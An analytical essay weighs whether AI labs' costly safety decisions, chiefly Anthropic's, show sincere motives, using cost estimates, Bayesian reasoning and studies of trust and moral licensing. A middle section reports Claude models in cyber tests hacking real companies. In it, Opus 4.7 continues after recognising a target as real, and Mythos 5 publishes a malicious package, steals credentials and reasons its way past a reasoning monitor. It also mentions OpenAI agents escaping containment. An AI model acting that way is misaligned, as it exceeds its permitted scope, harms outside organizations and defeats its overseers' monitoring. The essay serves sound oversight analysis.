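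In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on his fears about AI, Sacks accused the company of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering (Investor.bg, *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian version of a CNBC report). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who oversee it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was scaring governments into adopting rules that would suit it and hurt startups.

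Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more. Suppose a rule adds 50 cents to a rival's cost for each unit of AI service and 20 cents to Anthropic's. If the rival raises its price by 50 cents, Anthropic can do the same and keep an extra 30 cents per unit.

SB 53's costs hardly depend on how much a company sells, so they give rivals no reason to raise their prices. A developer has to write and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. If that takes 20 people at $400,000 each, it costs $8 million a year, whether the company serves a thousand customers or a million.

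The law's main duties also don't apply to the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. They cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach.

| Who pays | Effect of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $8 million a year in this example, or 0.2% of its 2025 revenue, and less in practice because it already published a framework |
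| Other large developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta | The same duties, with more new work for any that had done less |
| A developer just above the revenue threshold | $8 million would be 1.6% of revenue, small compared with the cost of training such a model |
| Startups below the thresholds | Almost nothing directly |

Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to many state laws together. If 50 states each passed a different law that cost $8 million a year to comply with, the total would be $400 million a year, which Google could afford far more easily than a company earning $600 million. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year federal ban helped keep that possible. Future federal rules could also favor Anthropic. Wilcox, writing for a conservative outlet, argues that Anthropic benefits from suspicion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with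 its closed and expensive ones. A rule requiring developers to monitor their users would be nearly impossible for open-weight developers to follow but easy for Anthropic.

Anthropic said it wanted rivals to follow the same transparency rules because, without them, labs building ever more powerful models would be tempted to cut their safety programs to compete. A legal minimum would protect Anthropic from rivals that did so. But a lab that cared only about profit could cut its own program instead, unless it needed that program to keep its staff or customers.

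Some critics have the opposite complaint, that Anthropic supports only weak rules. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, contrasts Anthropic's support for SB 53 with its opposition to SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and Amodei then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so "opposition" is too strong for the company's final position. Lansing also discusses a *Politico* report that Anthropic was quietly promoting a federal bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Officials could rarely show that such a danger was imminent, so the bill would seldom require Anthropic to give anything up.

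Other rules that Anthropic supports could hurt its business more. It has called for industry-wide standards on using AI to speed up AI development, which is the core of its business plan. It acknowledged in its S-1 that such rules "would apply to us" and could slow its growth. They would also slow its main rivals.

SB 53 placed little burden on Anthropic and fitted what it already did, but Anthropic could foresee Sacks's hostility, and OpenAI was lobbying for fewer safeguards. Perhaps nine in ten sincere labs and two in three profit-only labs would have endorsed the bill in Anthropic's position. On those estimates, the endorsement raises the probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to only 57%. Continuing to campaign after the government's punishments of 2026 is somewhat better evidence. If 80% of sincere labs and 45% of profit-only labs would have continued, it would raise the probability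 from 50% to 64%. Anthropic did have something to gain, as the capture argument holds, but its gain from SB 53 itself was too small to explain much.

### Telling a sacrifice from an investment

One way to estimate *b* is to look at what profit-driven rivals did. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of Anthropic's refusal, which suggests refusing did not look profitable. It also adopted safeguards like those of ASL-3 within eight weeks, which suggests they cost little compared with what they brought in.

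Comparing a cautious lab with a profit-only rival can mislead when there is room for only one cautious lab. Suppose customers who prefer a cautious supplier spend $2 billion a year, and attracting them costs a lab $1.2 billion in other sales. A lab that has them to itself gains $800 million. If a second lab split the $2 billion with it, each would lose $200 million. A profit-only rival would therefore stay away, and the cautious lab would look principled even though it was also maximizing profit. The right comparison is with a profit-only lab in the same position, with the same staff, customers and reputation, but no such lab exists.

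How much a lab publicizes a measure is another clue to whether it expected a private benefit. Anthropic seems to have told nobody outside the company at the time about its spring freeze on new training environments, so it cannot have expected much public credit for it. Some measures, such as banning a class of customers, cannot be kept secret, so the test is whether the lab sought more attention than the measure required. Even a measure the lab never announces can still bring a private benefit, because employees usually know what their company has done.

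A benefit also has to have been foreseeable to weaken the signal. The jump in Claude downloads after the Pentagon refusal depended partly on OpenAI's deal the next day, which Anthropic could not have predicted. But by April 2026 Anthropic had seen a public stand put its app at the top of Apple's App Store, so it had more reason to expect that withholding Mythos would attract favorable attention. A lab's later sacrifices are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than its earlier ones if the earlier ones brought benefits.

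A company's statements to investors can show whether it expects safety sacrifices to increase profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz concludes that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". If Anthropic's leaders thought such sacrifices reliably increased profits, they would have had reason to emphasize them to investors. Downplaying them suggests that the leaders expected investors to see safety as an expense, although lawyers also make prospectuses cautious.

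A lab that takes a safety measure for profit should drop it when it is no longer profitable. Tech Trenches applies this test to Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company made at a valuation of about $4 billion, kept at $183 billion and removed at $380 billion. Tech Trenches does not claim that the rising valuation caused the change. A pause would have cost more at the higher valuation, but Anthropic could also have afforded a larger loss, so the timing is weak evidence of its motive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sincere lab could have dropped the promise for that reason, and so could one that cared only about profit.

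Anthropic's political campaigning is a clearer example of persistence. According to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), the company expected to remain a target and had no plans to change its behavior. Announcing a plan is easy, but by then Anthropic had continued for a year after Sacks's attack. The test is less useful when outsiders can't tell whether an action still benefits the lab, and a sincere lab may also stop an action that no longer improves safety.

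### Why a benefit does not disprove sincerity

A lab that wants to improve safety has good reason to look for measures that also benefit it. If it can afford to lose $1 billion, it can take five measures that each cost $200 million and bring nothing back. If each measure also brings in $100 million, it can take ten. Many of a competent, sincere lab's safety measures would therefore also benefit the lab, and a record of only measures that brought nothing back might show poor management.

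Competition has a similar effect. Training frontier models takes billions of dollars, which investors and cloud companies provide because they expect a return. A sincere lab whose precautions never brought a commercial benefit would probably fall behind and drop out of the comparison. The remaining labs are those that could afford to follow their principles and those that had no such principles.

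Private benefits make it harder to tell these labs apart. Bénabou and Tirole's work on individuals similarly implies that rewarding a good deed creates doubt about whether the person did it for its own sake. Rosenstock adds that questioning what a signal means need not be an accusation, because a signal can mislead without anyone intending it to. If the Pentagon refusal helped Anthropic recruit researchers, it is less informative about Anthropic's sincerity than it first appeared, but recruiting was not necessarily the reason for it.

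### The cases compared

Each percentage below is the probability that a lab is sincere, for an observer who started at 50% and used the guessed rates for that case. An action below 60% barely distinguishes a sincere lab from one that cares only about profit, and even 80% leaves plenty of doubt. Most of the costs are also rough estimates. The percentages cannot simply be combined, because the decisions are not independent.

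| Case | Expected cost | Main private benefits | Who chose it | How strongly it separates the two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stages the release of GPT-2, 2019 | Staff time, almost no revenue | Press coverage, recruits, investors' interest | OpenAI | Very weakly |
| Anthropic delays the first Claude, 2022–23 | Perhaps $50–250 million | Staff trust, savings on running the service | Anthropic | Moderately (62%) |
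| ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, 2025 | 5–30% more computing to run the model, 5% of staff on security | A quick launch within its policy, protection from theft | Anthropic, under its own policy | Moderately (60–69%) |
| Ban on Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Less copying, political credit | Anthropic | Moderately (67%) |
| Support for chip controls | Nvidia's goodwill | Weaker Chinese rivals, more chips | Anthropic | Weakly (56%) |
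| Support for SB 53 and other AI rules | About $8 million a year, $20 million in donations, White House hostility | Influence over rules, rivals under the same duties | Anthropic | Weakly to moderately (57–64%) |
| Pentagon refusal, 2026 | $430–860 million | Staff loyalty, reputation, new users | Anthropic refused, the government set the penalties | Moderately to strongly (63–80%) |
| Withholding Mythos Preview, 2026 | $100–600 million in profit, or almost nothing if chips were short | Publicity, less copying, a reason for the delay | Anthropic | Weakly to strongly (59–74%) |
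| Suspension of Fable 5, 2026 | Up to $230 million in sales | None | US government | Not at all |
| 30-day data storage, 2026 | Perhaps $340–840 million in one quarter, estimated afterwards | Catching copyists and attackers | Anthropic, which later eased it | Moderately (67%) |
| Moving engineers to security, 2026 | About $15 million, plus delayed features | Better security and reliability | Anthropic | Moderately (61%) |
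| Anthropic's August pauses, 2026 | Little | Fewer break-ins by its own models | Anthropic | Very weakly |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | About $150 million for a two-week delay | Lower risk of another attack, a better legal position | OpenAI | Very weakly (54%) |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | $90–500 million | Avoiding a faulty product and a scandal | OpenAI | Weakly (58%) |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Small for a lab willing to break it | Recruits, officials' goodwill | Anthropic, which withdrew it in 2026 | Very weakly when made (51%) |
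| Offer to slow down if all rivals do, 2026 | About $31 million | Favorable coverage | Anthropic | Very weakly |

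## What sincerity does and does not show about safety

Even if outsiders could prove that a lab's leaders would give up billions of dollars for safety, the lab might still release a dangerous model because it misjudged the model, made a mistake in testing, or did not know how to make the model safe. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust within organizations, split trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular field. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

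A person can have any of these without the others. In one of their examples, a mentor who means well but lacks ability does not know whom to tell about an employee's problems, and so damages the employee's career.

A lab's costly decisions are evidence about its benevolence and integrity. Turning away profitable customers for a stated reason suggests that the lab cares about something besides profit and acts on its words. But an observer will see this as integrity only if they also accept the lab's principles. Hegseth could have agreed that Anthropic kept to its principles on surveillance and weapons and still denied that it had integrity, because he rejected those principles.

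The same decisions are little evidence of a lab's ability. Spence's job applicants could signal ability because studying was easier for the able ones. A lab that gives up $300 million in sales loses the same amount whether its engineers are excellent or careless. Ability also varies by field, so a company that trains excellent models may be poor at isolating the computers it tests them on.

### Break-ins during safety tests

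On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes "capture the flag" tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude also had no instructions about which systems were off limits. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

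| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had studied this case only briefly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
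| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Mythos 5 went the furthest. It tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It then found a free email service and used it to register with PyPI, the public library of Python software. Its package was online for about an hour. A security company's scanner installed the package, and the model stole credentials there and used them to get further into the company's systems.

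Anthropic found the break-ins because OpenAI had just disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 23 July, two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own test records and stopped all its cyber tests. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organizations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) took the episode as a sign that even top developers can be caught off guard by flaws their models exploit.

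US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August and found its answers insufficient. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. He also asked again whether there had been any other incidents. Anthropic had discovered a fourth, from January, in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. It disclosed that incident a week after Casar's second letter.

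The July search missed the January case because Anthropic relied on AI agents to pick out the relevant records, and they overlooked some. Anthropic found the missing records while collecting transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

### What the break-ins show about ability

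The mistakes were basic. Checking before each test that the machines were offline would probably have prevented the break-ins, and watching the tests live could have cut the break-ins short. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its August account described the incidents as partly "a failure of operational security" and admitted relying largely on a single layer of defense.

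At least one of the break-ins happened in April, the month Anthropic began moving product engineers to security work. Anthropic says that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Moving the engineers was some evidence that Anthropic cared about security, but it did not show that Anthropic knew where its security was weak.

Anthropic argued in July that its case differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, while Claude had used a connection that was already open. This difference suggests that Claude was less determined to escape, but not that Anthropic was more competent, because the open connection was a flaw that Anthropic or Irregular could have found without new research.

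The August Risk Report revealed another lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap began the month Anthropic launched Opus 4 with those classifiers as its main new safeguard. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, and the classifiers still screened Anthropic's ordinary traffic. But anyone who took the launch as proof that the safeguard covered every use of the model would have been wrong for eleven months.

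Neither lapse shows that Anthropic is less competent than other labs. OpenAI's containment failed twice in about ten weeks. Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, although the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Labs that look harder for their failures will find more of them, so a count of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank labs.

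Anthropic's handling of the break-ins is better evidence of its integrity than of its ability. It published an account of attacks that the victims had not noticed, and later corrected that account to its own disadvantage. Casar asked for the logs, but Anthropic withheld most of them, saying it had to protect the affected organizations. OpenAI's disclosure had also made silence riskier, since reporters and officials were likely to ask every lab the same question. If 85% of sincere labs and 50% of profit-only labs would have disclosed as much, an observer who started at even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 63%.

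### Why a sincere lab can still be unsafe

The break-ins also suggested that nobody yet knows how to align very capable models, which means making them reliably act as their developers intend. Better administration would not solve that problem. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

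Anthropic saw no warning of misbehavior this severe in its checks before release, and it could not find a single cause in the model's training. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic called the field "unsettled science".

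A sincere lab can spend more on an unsolved safety problem than a cynical one, and the spending may help. Anthropic found that adding training designed to improve alignment reduced biased reasoning in its models. But a lab can't use a method that nobody has invented, however much it spends, and until someone invents one, the safest course may be to wait.

Yet concern about safety can be a reason to race. Suppose a careful lab thinks that a rival would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built a very powerful model first, and that its own chance would be 6%. If the careful lab joins the race and each is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 8%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and this raises each one's risk by three percentage points, the average becomes 11%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out.

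The calculation depends on the lab's estimate of how much more careful it is than its rivals, which is hard to judge fairly. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Anthropic can reply that joining the race also lets it influence the others, and it says its RSP did so when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies. That influence could make up for the extra hurry, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does by judging Anthropic's sincerity.

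A lab that favors slowing down can still move fast. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's report, which estimated that scores on a set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Amodei published his call for a slower pace while METR was doing this work. He may be entirely sincere, since he asked for the whole industry to slow down, but the risk from Anthropic's models depends on how fast it actually develops them.

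Conviction can also bias a lab's judgment of its own products. In July Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and noted that its newest model had stopped on its own. On 31 August it acknowledged that its models had also reasoned toward convenient conclusions and acted recklessly. In September it added that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The newest model kept attacking in most reruns, which suggested that it had stopped by chance the first time.

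Anthropic attributed the early diagnosis to its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible. Any company would also rather blame a misconfigured machine than its main product. People who joined a lab because they thought it was the careful one may find good news about its models especially easy to accept. The revision counts in Anthropic's favor, but officials and customers had only the milder version for about a month.

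The people in charge can also change. If there were a 10% chance each year that people who cared less about safety than a lab's original leaders would take control of it, the lab would have a 59% chance of going five years without such a change. The founders' special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably make this less likely at Anthropic, but the people who hold those powers can change their minds or leave. A publicly traded company also has to answer to many shareholders who had no part in its earlier sacrifices.

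### Doing good and then doing harm

Past good conduct can also mislead because of what psychologists call "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) used archival records on 49 Fortune 500 firms and found that social responsibility at one time was associated with irresponsible treatment of staff, customers or communities later. The link was stronger where the chief executive displayed a moral image in public.

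In a University of California press release on the study, Nealon explained that the researchers started with the 2002 Fortune 500 and kept firms whose chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. They found roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The release gives the example of BP, whose chief executive, Tony Hayward, praised the company's safety record in 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people.

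Forty-nine firms is a small sample, and a correlation over time does not prove that the good deeds caused the bad ones. A company that expects trouble, for example, might invest in good works beforehand to soften the criticism. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* provides stronger evidence of causation, because its researchers hired more than 1,500 workers and varied whether the employer supported a social cause. That support led 24% more workers to shirk their main duties. However, this was misconduct by staff against their employer, which differs considerably from a lab's leaders taking risks with the public.

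The general effect is also in doubt. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) estimated it at about 0.31 standard deviations, a modest size, and found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Later analyses that correct for this bias find a smaller effect, and perhaps none when nobody is watching the participants. If being watched matters, licensing could plausibly occur at AI labs, which make many of their sacrifices in public and whose leaders write essays about their principles.

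Licensing would weaken the inference from a past sacrifice to future conduct. A lab that gives up a net 350 has shown that its *v* was above 350 when it decided. If its leaders then feel they have done their part and their *v* falls to 300, they would refuse the same sacrifice next time. Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard just before the Opus 4 launch could reflect licensing, but ordinary cost-cutting explains the change just as well, and nobody has tested AI labs for the effect.

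### Where motive still decides the outcome

Motive matters most where nobody else can make the decision. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its release decisions are judgment calls, and few rules limit that judgment. Its own policy still requires a delay under some conditions, but those conditions depend on how Anthropic reads the evidence about its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

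Suppose a safety test gives an ambiguous result a week before a launch. No law specifies whether the lab should wait, and no outsider knows the result. A lab with a high *v* will probably give its engineers time to run the test again. A lab with a *v* of zero will launch unless it fears a scandal, even if its engineers are equally skilled. Over many such decisions, this difference could matter more than any single public sacrifice.

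Sincerity also makes warnings from inside a lab more believable, which matters because labs are often the only ones with the evidence. Suppose an observer thinks a danger has a 30% chance of being real, and that a sincere lab would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A lab that used warnings as advertising would also warn 80% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not.

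| Observer's belief that the lab is sincere | Probability that the danger is real, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 100% | 77% |

A costly decision that raises an observer's belief in a lab's sincerity from 50% to 80% makes the lab's later warnings more persuasive, even on unrelated subjects. The effect has a limit, because sincere people can be wrong. If a sincere but overanxious lab warned 30% of the time when there was no danger, an observer fully confident in its sincerity would put the probability of danger after a warning at only 53%. A warning is most useful when it comes from people who are both honest and good at judging the danger.

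The reaction to METR's report suggests how much people discount warnings from labs. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people inside the labs had already been saying loudly that AI was speeding up their research. Many readers changed their minds only when an outside group said so. He thought they should have believed the insiders sooner, but their caution is understandable, because saying its AI is improving quickly also helps a lab raise money.

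### What outsiders have to check

A lab's motive does not show whether a machine is offline, whether a classifier is running or how dangerous a model is. Different evidence is suited to each of these questions.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Will the lab give up profit for safety? | Costly decisions, up to about the price it has already paid |
| Is the lab likely to report a failure that nobody else has noticed? | Its past disclosures, and laws that punish silence |
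| Are the safeguards working as the lab describes? | Audits with access to logs and systems |
| How dangerous is a model? | Tests by people who do not gain from a good result |
| Can anyone align much more capable models? | Research, since even careful tests can miss the problem |
| Will future leaders keep the same priorities? | Law, and charter provisions that they cannot change alone |

Outside audits have disagreed with Anthropic's judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence and the RSP as showing that Anthropic had already passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic could be completely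 sincere and still have misjudged whether its models had crossed a threshold it set itself.

These audits were voluntary, and Anthropic set some of their limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it removed nothing. METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts, but readers could not check how it had reached those conclusions.

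Anthropic said the cuts protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a lab protecting trade secrets would make the same one. Readers still have to judge Anthropic's sincerity to decide which motive applied, although they now also have an outside group's word for the conclusions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but labs give it access and free use of their models, and it needs their cooperation to continue.

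A law could reduce this dependence by giving an official examiner the right to see the removed evidence in confidence. The examiner could then tell the public whether the evidence supported the conclusions, without showing it to rivals. Mayer and colleagues noted that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust if outside controls will punish deceit, but that strong controls make trust harder to develop because observers cannot tell whether good conduct comes from the person or the rule. Stricter AI laws would therefore make a lab's motives harder to see but also less important.

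Although laws cannot require a lab to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve, they can require precautions that people already understand, such as confirming that a test machine is offline before using it to run a model trained to hack, and keeping records that an outsider can inspect.
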